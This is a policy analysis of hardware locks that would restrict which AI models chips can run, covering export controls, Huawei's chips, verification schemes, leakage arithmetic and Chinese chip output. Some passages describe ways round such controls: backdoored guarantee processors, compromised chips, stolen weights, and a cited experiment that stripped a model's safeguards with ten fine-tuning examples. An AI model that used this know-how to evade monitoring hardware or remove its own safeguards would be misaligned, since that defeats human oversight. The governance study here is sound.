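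At a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", though he was open to closer coordination on an equal footing. This is a serious problem for the supply-concentration argument, because the Netherlands is one of Belfield's five essential countries and ASML gives it more leverage than most. If the Dutch will resist an American rule about machines for China, they may well resist one about which models Dutch citizens can run. But their complaint is largely about who decides, and a jointly written agreement might avoid it.

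A looser US-led alliance, Pax Silica, already exists to secure the supply chain for AI. Its founding members include Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. But the Washington think tank CEPA calls its commitments vague and its criteria for joining unclear.

The memory controls that BIS added in December 2024 are narrower. They can limit how many data-center chips Huawei finishes until Chinese memory makers catch up, but they do much less to limit graphics cards for home computers, which generally use another kind of memory.

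#### The guidance on Huawei's chips

The third lever applies to people who use Chinese chips. General Prohibition 10 of the American export rules forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, use or service a controlled item while knowing that someone has broken the rules in connection with it. Being aware that a violation is highly probable counts as knowing. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) applies this to powerful Chinese AI chips. BIS reasons that their makers probably used American software or equipment without the required licenses, so the chips are probably the product of a violation. BIS names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples and warns users in the United States and abroad of fines, prison and loss of export privileges.

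By publishing the warning, BIS made it hard for a company to plead ignorance. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) compares this to how BIS treated aircraft that flew to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. BIS published a list of the planes, and anyone who then serviced one risked prosecution. Lichtenbaum, a former Commerce Department official, reports that BIS officials take a similarly broad view of Chinese chips. They would object to a company supplying a part for a server that contains one, or updating software that supports one, though the legal basis for this is unclear.

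The agency first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates American export controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025). In the guidance itself, the agency warned only that such use "risks violating" them.

The guidance could deter a multinational bank or cloud company that needs American technology. If a foundry rule required locks, the guidance's prohibition could also apply to customers of a European designer that had deceived TSMC into making unlocked chips. But the guidance covers only chips above the performance threshold for export controls, so it may not cover a weaker card that can still run a useful model.

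#### Imports, rentals and private buyers

An import or sales ban would fill some of that gap. A country in the regime could forbid shops, online marketplaces and data centers from selling or installing AI chips without a lock, whatever the chips' performance. This would probably keep unlocked chips out of most companies and big retailers. It would be harder to stop small parcels, secondhand sales and chips inside other products. *Taking on the World's Factory*, a Federation of American Scientists article about older Chinese chips, treats protecting defense and critical infrastructure as a "baseline test" of whether the United States can screen imports for national security. Inspecting home computers for unlocked chips would be far more ambitious.

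A private buyer in a country outside the regime could order an unlocked graphics card from a Chinese website. The foundry rule does not apply to the Chinese maker in practice, and no import ban blocks the purchase. The guidance covers only cards above the American performance threshold. A buyer of such a card may be breaking American law, but local police have no duty to enforce it, and a private person has few American export privileges to lose. Limits on equipment and memory might make the card expensive or hard to find, but they would not make it illegal.

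Belfield's agreement could reach this buyer indirectly if members sold their best chips only to countries that controlled unlocked ones. A government that wanted a large Nvidia data center might then pass an import ban to get it. Belfield would use access to chips to secure rules for advanced AI, and a condition about small imports would extend that idea. Governments would resent the condition. Belfield expects that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could object even to the original agreement.

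The rule of November 2026 sets a partial precedent for rentals. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that will provide companies with headquarters or a parent in China with computing above a threshold equal to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A model-lock regime could similarly refuse new chips to any data center that rented out unlocked ones. That would put pressure on companies that use both locked and unlocked chips, but it would not affect a data center that bought only from Huawei.

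### Wider exports and China's response

Supporters also claim that hardware controls could let American companies export more, which would leave less room for outside suppliers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that broad restrictions make foreign customers look for Chinese chips, while generous exports make smuggling easier. It says location checks would let the government approve more sales without losing track of the chips.

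O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious. They think regulators might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before withdrawing existing controls, and would probably keep other defenses as well. They find it more plausible that hardware controls would spare additional countries from restrictions. Such controls might help avert restrictions like those in the November rule, in which BIS cited the risk of diversion and imposed new license requirements on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned customers.

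rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a similar bargain. It would lower the number of ordinary chips that customers in less trusted countries could buy without a full license, but let them buy up to about 1,700 if the extra chips had a government "High Security" certificate. That limit came from an earlier framework, the AI Diffusion Rule, most of which BIS has now rescinded. The idea of trading security features for easier exports does not depend on it.

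These bargains are mainly about where chips go and who controls them, and a location check or operating license would serve that purpose better than a lock on models. A model lock would help if Washington were worried about what a trusted owner might run. If the only concern about a customer is smuggling, the lock would restrict that customer without addressing the concern. Supporters therefore cannot assume that a model lock would open as many markets as a location check.

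In the longer term, cutting China off from foreign machines, memory or chips gives it more reason to pay for its own, even if they are worse at first. Chen (2026) makes this objection in *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which has an obvious interest in discouraging the controls. But CNAS, which supports hardware controls, also warns that far-reaching export restrictions could lead to the "de-Americanization" of chip supply chains. Belfield accepts that a Secure Chips Agreement would encourage smuggling, models that need less computing, and domestic chip industries.

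Belfield replies that existing export controls already create these incentives, and in 2024 judged China to be years if not decades from self-sufficiency. This is a fair answer to the claim that a lock would prompt China to start replacing American chips, since China was trying to do so long before anyone proposed to lock them. It is a weaker answer to the claim that more pressure would speed up that effort, especially if the MATCH Act also cut off Dutch machines and the engineers who service them. The controls could reduce the supply of unlocked chips for several years but increase it afterward.

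That timing is awkward for a lock, which CNAS estimates could take up to four years to develop, with more time needed before locked chips reach buyers. Some of the legal controls would also weaken over the same period. The United States claims authority over Huawei's chips because their makers probably used American software or equipment. If China learned to design and make a competitive AI chip entirely with its own tools, the foreign direct product rule would no longer cover that chip, and the guidance against using it would lose its main legal basis.

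## The case that Chinese makers must be part of the agreement

Some advocates of hardware controls think a lock can apply worldwide only if China requires it too. Once China can make competitive chips with its own tools, only Beijing could force Huawei or Moore Threads to build in a lock, and it would want a say in how the lock works and whom it restricts.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the most detailed plan for such an agreement. Aarne also co-wrote the CNAS report on secure chips. The plan would add a smaller processor to each AI chip and seal both in a tamper-resistant case. This "guarantee processor" would monitor what enters and leaves the AI chip. It could prove what the chip had computed, or block computations that broke agreed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the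 first report in the same series, proposes using the processor as a trusted third party between states that will not show each other their AI work.

Aarne and Petrie focus mainly on the most powerful models and the data centers that train and run them. But one of their options would restrict a chip to running particular models with their safeguards on, which is close to the lock this debate is about. They doubt that any chip could recognize malicious use in general, since a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them.

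They also concede that no technical mechanism could stop a country that produces its own chips from leaving out the guarantee processor. They propose an agreement that rivals could trust, with enough inspection to expose cheating and enough benefit to make staying worthwhile.

### A design that rivals could trust

Beijing would be unlikely to adopt a lock that American intelligence might have weakened. Aarne and Petrie recall the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Flaws in a physical enclosure could be even harder to find, because the science of tamper resistance is less developed than cryptography.

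One remedy is for experts from all sides to review an existing design, preferably an open-source one such as the OpenTitan security chip. The designers would have to justify every choice, so a choice with a hidden purpose would stand out. Governments that still had doubts could design the parts together from scratch. Aarne and Petrie think the physical case probably needs to be designed jointly, whereas reviewers could check existing software and processor designs.

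Governments that could not work together might instead put two guarantee processors in each device, with each bloc designing and making one to the same specification. All traffic would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. The blocs would still have to protect the circuit that compares the outputs, perhaps by putting one bloc's case inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the security parts might raise their cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

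A doubled design would also answer part of the market-loss argument. A French bank might distrust a lock controlled by the US government, but it could trust one that American and Chinese engineers had each built to block the other's backdoors, as long as it believed the two governments were not colluding.

The engineering is at an early stage. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much a guarantee processor would slow a chip by handling all its traffic. Ansari would accept hardware that reveals tampering, even if it can't prevent it. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work to a similar standard, but applying it to chips requires somebody to visit them.

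### Factories, registers and thresholds

A sound design would not help if a factory secretly altered it. Aarne and Petrie propose locking manufacturing machines so that they could make only the agreed guarantee processor unless an international body gave permission to make something else. Each major bloc would keep a representative on site, and a different organization would test the output. If the blocs used their existing factories, this could put Chinese inspectors in TSMC's plants and American inspectors in SMIC's.

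Inspectors would also take apart a small random sample of finished devices. If they test a share *p* of all devices and *n* devices are compromised, the chance that they test at least one bad device is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Testing 1 device in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones, since 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.63. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote mislabels the formula as the chance of catching none, but the 63% is right.) The same sampling rate works much less well against a small batch:

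| Compromised devices | Chance of testing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The calculation assumes that the test always reveals the tampering. It favors inspectors looking for a secret training cluster, which would need thousands of chips. Someone who wants to run a forbidden model may need only one chip. As a safeguard, Aarne and Petrie would distribute devices to customers at random, so a saboteur would not know where to buy the altered ones.

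The agreement would also have to cover chips that never had a lock. An international body would keep a register of unlocked AI chips above some performance level, along with data centers, chip factories and important manufacturing equipment. The register would start with a census based on chip makers' records, and some older chips might be returned to have a lock fitted. Inspectors would then make random visits to check that nobody was gathering unlocked chips into large clusters. Aarne and Petrie expect good coverage because a small number of multinational companies own most data-center chips, but they admit that inspectors could not rule out secret government facilities, and they count on intelligence agencies to look for them.

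They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, partly because criminals who owned such cards would be unlikely to have the weights of powerful models. This reasoning holds for models whose weights stay inside locked data centers, but not for open-weight models. An agreement meant to stop people from running dangerous downloaded models might therefore also need to limit the publication of weights. China leads in open-weight models, so its participation could matter as much for limiting their publication as for controlling chips.

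The members would have to agree on which chips need the lock. Aarne and Petrie find the American export rule of October 2023 somewhat encouraging. After it took effect, widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds, which suggests that the rule covered the right chips. But the members would have to keep renegotiating the threshold as models and chips improved, and Aarne and Petrie make their concession about independent chip makers when they discuss this problem. If Beijing thought a new threshold too strict, it could go on making unlocked chips that the old one had allowed.

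The rules inside the locked chips would be harder to abandon. In the basic version of the plan, every major state or bloc would have to sign each update with its own private key, so any one of them could block a change to the rules. An update might last three months, after which the chips would stop working unless all the members signed a new one or a majority extended the old one.

With a model lock, the effect of that veto would depend on whether chips allowed or blocked new models by default. If chips ran everything except a list of banned models, Beijing could protect a Chinese model by refusing to sign the ban. If chips ran only approved models, Washington and Beijing could each keep the other's new models off every locked chip. Either government might find the second arrangement very hard to accept.

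### Would either side break the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to examine whether two rival blocs would keep an agreement. If both keep it, each receives 1. If one breaks it, the other does too once it finds out, and they race to develop AI without restrictions. Winning the race is worth *W*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe, such as a major war or losing control of an AI system, is worth 0.

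Let *r* be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the bloc that cheats first wins if it does not. Cheating has an expected value of *W*(1 − *r*)*q*, so the agreement is stable when

*W*(1 − *r*)*q* < 1.

In their main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. A bloc would then cheat only if it thought doing so gave it more than a 74% chance of winning. Other values give quite different limits:

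| Value of winning (*W*) | Risk of catastrophe (*r*) | Agreement is stable if the cheater's chance of winning (*q*) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

If the risk is high enough, cheating is not worthwhile even for a bloc that is certain to win the race. Under the inequality, this is true when *r* > 1 − 1/*W*, or above 33% when *W* is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie write the condition as *r* > 1/*W*, which is equivalent only when *W* is 2.

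The 10% figure comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie reason that the risk would be higher without international coordination. The value of winning is more of a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. They acknowledge that a government would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the main example would fall from 74% to about 68%.

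In the model, a cheater could gain a larger lead under a lock than under an agreement that only verifies what chips do. A country that catches its rival cheating on a verification agreement can respond at once, because its own chips are unrestricted. Under a lock, the cheater may have spent years finding a way around it while the other side's chips are still restricted. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable, though its collapse could set off a faster and more dangerous race.

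The model also leaves out a milder form of cheating that matters more here. China could keep its promises about frontier AI while its companies sold some unlocked chips abroad or its officials failed to look closely at missing stock. The US might not end the agreement over this, but criminals could still buy the chips.

An agreement that would be stable may still never be made, because a country that is already ahead may prefer to race. With *W* at 1.5, a leader that gave itself an 80% chance of winning would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the country behind could offer concessions. At present, the United States might well be the reluctant party. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews's *US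 and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Would Beijing join?

Chinese officials take the loss of human control over AI seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the concern to a September 2024 safety framework, written under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The framework raised the possibility of a future AI copying itself and seeking power. A 2025 version added "preventing loss of control" to its principles, and Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control.

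In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a stronger warning in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). 青原 (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and could come to threaten human survival. The essay also describes criminals using AI to attack water and power systems in several cities, and using open-source tools to mass-produce false content. These dangers are closer to the harms that a model lock would try to prevent.

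But 青原 does not propose hardware locks or chip inspections, and several of the essay's positions would make them difficult. 青原 opposes imposing a single regulatory template and defends each country's right to choose its own approach. 青原 also blames unilateral export controls and exclusive "small circles" of countries for destroying trust and holding back cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment, and would begin cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

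The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, and in September they agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a new dialogue would include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release. After the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs reports that China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

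These steps would help with a hardware agreement mainly by building trust. A government can send an alert without letting anyone into its factories. Shared testing methods might eventually help an authority decide which models to approve, but neither side has to follow the other's results.

A more modest technical agreement might be easier for China to accept. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centers, combined with a jointly checked facility that could examine sensitive computations without revealing them. They judge that countries cannot verify rules on data-center computing today but could after a few years of serious effort. If the verification hardware sat beside the AI chips, Huawei might not have to redesign its products. This approach would not address models running on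 home computers.

Chinese distrust of American technology, as in the allegations of backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chip, is a further obstacle. In September 2026, according to The Straits Times, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger the country's critical infrastructure. A joint or doubled lock is meant to address this distrust, but the institutions that distrust each other most would have to work closely together to build one.

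Beijing might be more comfortable with a lock whose keys it alone controlled. A Chinese chip with such a lock would run only the models Beijing had approved, wherever the buyer lived. Such chips would help an American-led regime only as far as its list of approved models overlapped with Beijing's. The overlap could be small for open-weight models, since Chinese developers promote them partly because security teams can modify them for defensive work, and a lock that rejected altered copies would prevent this.

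China also has a commercial reason to stay out of the agreement, since Huawei could pick up sales that American chips lost because of the lock. The stricter the lock, the more valuable this advantage would become, and Beijing would give it up by signing.

Washington could offer to relax its export controls in return, which is probably the best incentive it has. The controls do bother Beijing. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that on November 17 the Chinese foreign ministry called the latest American restrictions economic coercion and promised to take "necessary measures". But the offer may be losing value. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under license, and Bessent said in November that they had ordered few while China tries to build its own alternatives. Bessent thought China was probably many years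 behind. If the gap narrows, Beijing will need American chips less and will have more unlocked chips of its own to sell.

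## How many unlocked chips it takes to defeat the purpose

Even a strict regime would leave some unlocked chips in use, from Chinese factories or from stock sold before the lock existed. The number needed to defeat the lock's purpose depends on what that purpose is.

A regulator might want to keep a dangerous model from every small group that might misuse it, for example out of fear that it could help terrorists make a biological weapon, where a single success could be catastrophic. The lock would then fail as soon as one capable group had enough unlocked chips to run one copy. A regulator might instead want to limit how much people use the model, because one copy looking for ways into company networks is a nuisance, but a million copies could overwhelm the networks' defenders. Success would then depend on how much of the world's computing power was unlocked, and a few unlocked servers would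 hardly matter.

Aarne and Petrie make a similar distinction when they list possible attacks on their own scheme. Someone trying to break the rules on using or fine-tuning a model needs to compromise only a few chips, although doing it on a large scale takes many more. Stealing a powerful model's weights from a locked data center might take only one compromised device, and the thief could then run the model on any unlocked hardware with enough memory.

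According to Ball, some leading supporters of American export controls tend to agree that the controls will not stop China from developing frontier models. They want to deny China the economy-wide benefits of AI, which depend on having enough chips for widespread use.

The two aims overlap somewhat, because extra computing power can also make a model more capable. Ansari notes that a user can get better results without further training by letting a model reason longer, or by generating many answers and keeping the best. A group with a few servers could therefore run the same model as a large company but get worse results.

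### The memory a strong model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights are in fast memory, so memory usually sets the minimum number of chips. A model with *N* weights (parameters) stored at *b* bits each takes up *Nb*/8 bytes, so one trillion weights at 4 bits each take up 500 GB. A server with eight 128 GB chips has 1,024 GB, which leaves about half for working memory, such as the model's record of the conversation so far.

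Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fits this pattern. It has 1 trillion parameters and comes with 4-bit weights, according to All Things How's *Kimi K2.6*. vLLM is a popular open-source program that runs models, and its setup guide, *Kimi-K2.6*, explains how to run the model on a single Huawei Atlas 800 A3 server. The server has eight chips with 128 GB of memory each, and the software treats each chip as two 64 GB processors.

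In November 2026, Moonshot released the weights of a much stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and that Huawei has announced support for it on two of its systems. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A group that relied on downloaded weights would therefore not be limited to an outdated model.

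Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training its earlier Kimi K3 further, so the two should need about the same memory. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning most of its weights are divided into blocks called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), it uses 16 of its 896 experts, and about 104 billion parameters in all, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the chips still have to hold all the weights because the next token may need different experts.

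At 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 TB. The actual files are slightly larger, partly because they include scaling factors for the compressed weights. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* lists the version for Huawei's chips at 1.49 TB and describes a system of four Atlas servers. AMD puts the original at about 1.56 TB and fits it on eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 GB of memory each. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running the model on two Nvidia servers with 102.75 GB of weights on each chip.

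| Model and hardware | Chips | Total memory | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 on Huawei Atlas 800 A3 | 8 | 1,024 GB | about 500 GB |
| Kimi K3 on Huawei Atlas 800 A3 | 32 | 4,096 GB | about 1,490 GB |
| Kimi K3 on Nvidia H200 | 16 | 2,256 GB | about 1,640 GB |
| Kimi K3 on AMD MI355X | 8 | 2,304 GB | about 1,560 GB |

The regime would lock new Nvidia and AMD chips, but these examples suggest that 32 Huawei chips are more than the model needs. Two Atlas servers might hold the weights, with little working memory to spare. Further compression could reduce the number of chips again. The public *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* stores weights at about 2.5 bits each, which would bring the total to roughly 875 GB, small enough for one Atlas server. Compression this heavy usually makes a model less accurate, and somebody would have to make the format work on Huawei's chips.

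Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). At that rate, even 32 chips, or four servers, would be less than 0.003% of a year's shipments, and a thousand groups with that many each would need about 3%. The figures cover sales inside China and probably include chips with less memory, so they show how low the threshold is but not how easily a foreign group could get the hardware.

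Large-scale use would need far more chips. The settings in vLLM's guide let the four-server system handle up to 64 requests at a time, enough for a small group to run a few dozen AI agents. At the same ratio, a million agents working at once would need 500,000 chips, not much less than Huawei's shipments for half a year. The guide does not present these settings as the fastest possible, and a large operator could probably manage with fewer chips.

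### How the same market share can give opposite results

Two things limit leakage, the fraction *λ* of blocked use that moves to unlocked chips. Some users will not bother to move, and those who would may not find enough chips. Let *w* be the share of blocked use whose users are willing to move, *D* the number of chips that all the blocked use requires, and *C* the number of unlocked chips these users can get. Then

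*λ* = min(*w*, *C*/*D*).

Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips of equal speed, 5% of them (1 million) are unlocked, and *w* is 90%. These numbers are invented, but the requirement of 32 chips for every 64 agents comes from the Kimi K3 example.

In the first case, the regulator wants to keep a model from 200 criminal groups that each need one four-server system, or 6,400 chips in total. Even if the groups can buy or rent only 1% of the unlocked chips, that gives them 10,000. Supply does not limit them, so leakage is 90% and 180 groups get the model.

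In the second case, the regulator wants to stop companies and criminals from running 10 million forbidden agents at once. Running that many would take 5 million chips. Even if every unlocked chip in the world ran nothing but these agents, leakage would be only 20%.

| | Small groups | Large-scale use |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked share of all chips | 5% | 5% |
| Chips needed (*D*) | 6,400 | 5,000,000 |
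| Unlocked chips available (*C*) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Leakage (*λ*) | 90% | 20% |

To bring leakage down to half in the first case, the authorities would have to keep all but 3,200 unlocked chips, or 0.016% of the world's chips, away from the groups. In the second case, leakage would reach half only if the unlocked share rose from 5% to 12.5%. Real chips differ in speed, so a regulator would need to measure the unlocked share in computing power instead of counting chips.

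A 20% leakage rate would leave 2 million agents running, even though it may look like success. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agents do. A lock that made a kind of fraud much less common might still be worth having, but it would be a poor defense if the remaining agents could overwhelm a country's hospitals.

The first aim is even harder to meet if the regulator cannot accept a single failure. If each of *n* groups has the same independent chance *λ* of getting enough unlocked chips, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *λ*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the same formula as for sampling inspections. With 200 groups and leakage of only 1%, that chance is 87%. Keeping it below 10% would require leakage of about 0.05% or less. No control on a commercial product is likely to achieve that, so the lock could at most be one defense among several against a harm of this kind. It might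 still delay groups or force them to make purchases that the police could notice.

### Should consumer cards be exempt?

A lock that covered only data-center chips, the kind used in the examples so far, would leave graphics cards able to run any model that fits on them. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt graphics cards, although they found in 2025 that the best ones were not dramatically weaker than data-center chips for AI and were arguably better value.

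They argue that a government or big company would struggle to build a secret data center from gaming cards, because there are probably too few cards and a buyer who took a large fraction of them would stand out. Inspectors could also ask distributors to prove that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. That argument also works for a lock on downloaded models. But they also assume that criminals with a few cards would have no strong weights to run on them, which doesn't hold here because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

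Moonshot deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). How well that limit would hold depends on how Moonshot imposed it. If it trained the model to refuse, the limit would be fairly easy to remove. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undermined the safeguards of an OpenAI model with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. If Moonshot instead kept the relevant skills out of the model, a group would have to teach the model those skills, which is harder. Retraining a model of this size also takes more hardware than running it, but one skilled person could do it and publish the altered copy for everyone else.

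Model size gives some support for exempting consumer cards, though Aarne and Petrie do not rely on it. A gaming card with 32 GB of memory could hold at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, leaving no room for working memory. Kimi K3 would fill at least 47 such cards. So for now, exempting consumer cards would not let a typical home user run the strongest open-weight models at a practical speed.

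A regulator could not count on size to keep strong models off home computers for long. *Small models, big threats* (2026) analyzes more than 5,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and finds that the size needed for competitive benchmark scores fell by as much as tenfold in a year. If models of Kimi K3's ability shrank that quickly, an equivalent would have 280 billion parameters after one year and 28 billion after two. The 28-billion-parameter version would need about 14 GB of memory and fit on many gaming cards. A forecast of two years is too confident, though, because it uses the fastest decline in the study, and a small model that does well on benchmarks may still lack the specialized knowledge that made the larger one dangerous.

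The same study estimates how much computing power several campaigns of social harm would need, and finds that many would run easily on consumer hardware. A lock on data-center chips would therefore do little to limit widespread harm from such campaigns, even if outside suppliers had almost none of the market.

Aarne and Petrie consider the possibility that small amounts of computing could prove dangerous, but they still oppose restrictions on new consumer cards, because recalling the old ones would be impractical and criminals could keep using them. Even if new cards were locked, the unlocked cards already sold could run any model that fits on them. A lock on new cards could still restrict later models that need more memory than old cards have, though it would do less as models shrink. Aarne and Petrie would prefer to encourage makers to sell most consumer chips in a restricted form, like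 a game console that does not readily run arbitrary software. They suggest a small tax on unrestricted cards, or on the fast networking that lets many chips work together.

They also have a more general answer to the worry about shrinking models. Better algorithms help everyone, so the developers with the most chips should stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build defenses. A model that is dangerous today might be much less dangerous in three years. This is plausible for software flaws, since a stronger model could find them first, if the software's owners installed the fixes. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, because vaccines and protective equipment take time to make and distribute, no matter how good the model that designed them is.

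### Would a partial barrier be worth having?

Ball thinks controls on computing are unsuitable for governing domestic AI use. Besides predicting an underground market, Ball considers a mechanism that would inspect a chip's computations for malicious use. This would have the advantage of covering downloaded copies of open-weight models. But Ball argues that it would put a government-mandated security weakness in every frontier AI chip, and might let the government watch all the AI computing done on them. Ball cites the Chinese hackers who got into American telephone networks partly through a system that the law required for police wiretaps. Ball also shares the worry that controls push rival countries to build their own chips, and considers their eventual success inevitable.

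A lock that only checked certificates would avoid some of the surveillance problem, since it would not need to read a user's requests, but the underground market would remain. The best reply is that a barrier can be useful even if some people get around it. Ball accepts a similar standard for AI governance in general, saying it should aim for "a modicum of order" rather than absolute control.

Very little deters a casual user at present. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on their own computers, as Gomes points out. With a lock in place, a user whose computer blocked a model would have to find an unlocked chip, pay for it, wait for delivery and perhaps learn unfamiliar software, and many people would give up. Aarne and Petrie think that putting enforcement in all new data-center chips would create "a barrier even for well-resourced malicious actors", because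 stolen and smuggled chips would block the work too. Such enforcement would not stop a group that could buy chips from an outside supplier.

The value of such deterrence depends on who causes the harm. Suppose 1,000 people want to run a forbidden model, of whom 950 are merely curious and 50 are serious criminals. The lock stops 900 of the curious and 5 of the criminals, so 95 people still run the model and leakage is 9.5%. Suppose also that the criminals would have caused 90% of the harm. Since 45 of the 50 remain, the lock prevents only about 18% of it, and leakage measured by harm is about 82%. If the curious users would instead have caused most of the harm, through many small frauds and acts of harassment, the same lock would have prevented most of it.

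## How many AI chips Chinese makers produce and sell

If a foundry rule put a lock in every AI chip from TSMC and Samsung, most new unlocked chips would come from Huawei and its Chinese rivals. These companies already supply about half of the AI chips sold in China, and more than half by some measures. Worldwide, they probably account for only about 5% of new AI computing power, and few of their chips seem to leave China.

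### Who leads in China

The research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 (34%), 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000 (28%), up from a little over 300,000. The next four Chinese suppliers were Alibaba's T-Head with 7%, Cambricon with 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4% and Hygon with 3%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Moore Threads, which makes GPUs, is not on the list. IDC counted 991,000 GPUs in all, so all GPU makers other than Nvidia shipped 313,000 combined.

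In September 2026 Huawei's head, Eric Xu, said the company's Ascend AI chips had overtaken Nvidia's in sales in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei conceded that figures on Nvidia's share are hard to collect and relied on data it had obtained itself. If Xu meant the number of chips, IDC's count for the first half of the year contradicts the claim. Xu may still be right about revenue, or about the months since June.

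Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The same article reports that Nvidia told investors it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-center market and that its outlook assumed no revenue from that market. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers together to take in about $21 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

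Nvidia's statement is hard to reconcile with the figure of 678,000 chips. Nvidia began shipping small batches of its H200 to China, but ServerNews reports that they brought in less than 1% of its data-center revenue in the second quarter. Nvidia sells well over a million AI chips a quarter, so that would be tens of thousands of H200s at most. 凤凰网 notes that IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's share, or whether they included the B200 and B300, which American rules bar from China. The rest of the 678,000 may be weaker models, or chips that reached China through middlemen.

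Huawei became the largest source of AI computing power in China during the year before April 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The ranking uses the makers' advertised speeds, which may differ from what users get. Nvidia fell behind when the US government tightened controls on the H20, the weakened chip Nvidia had designed for China.

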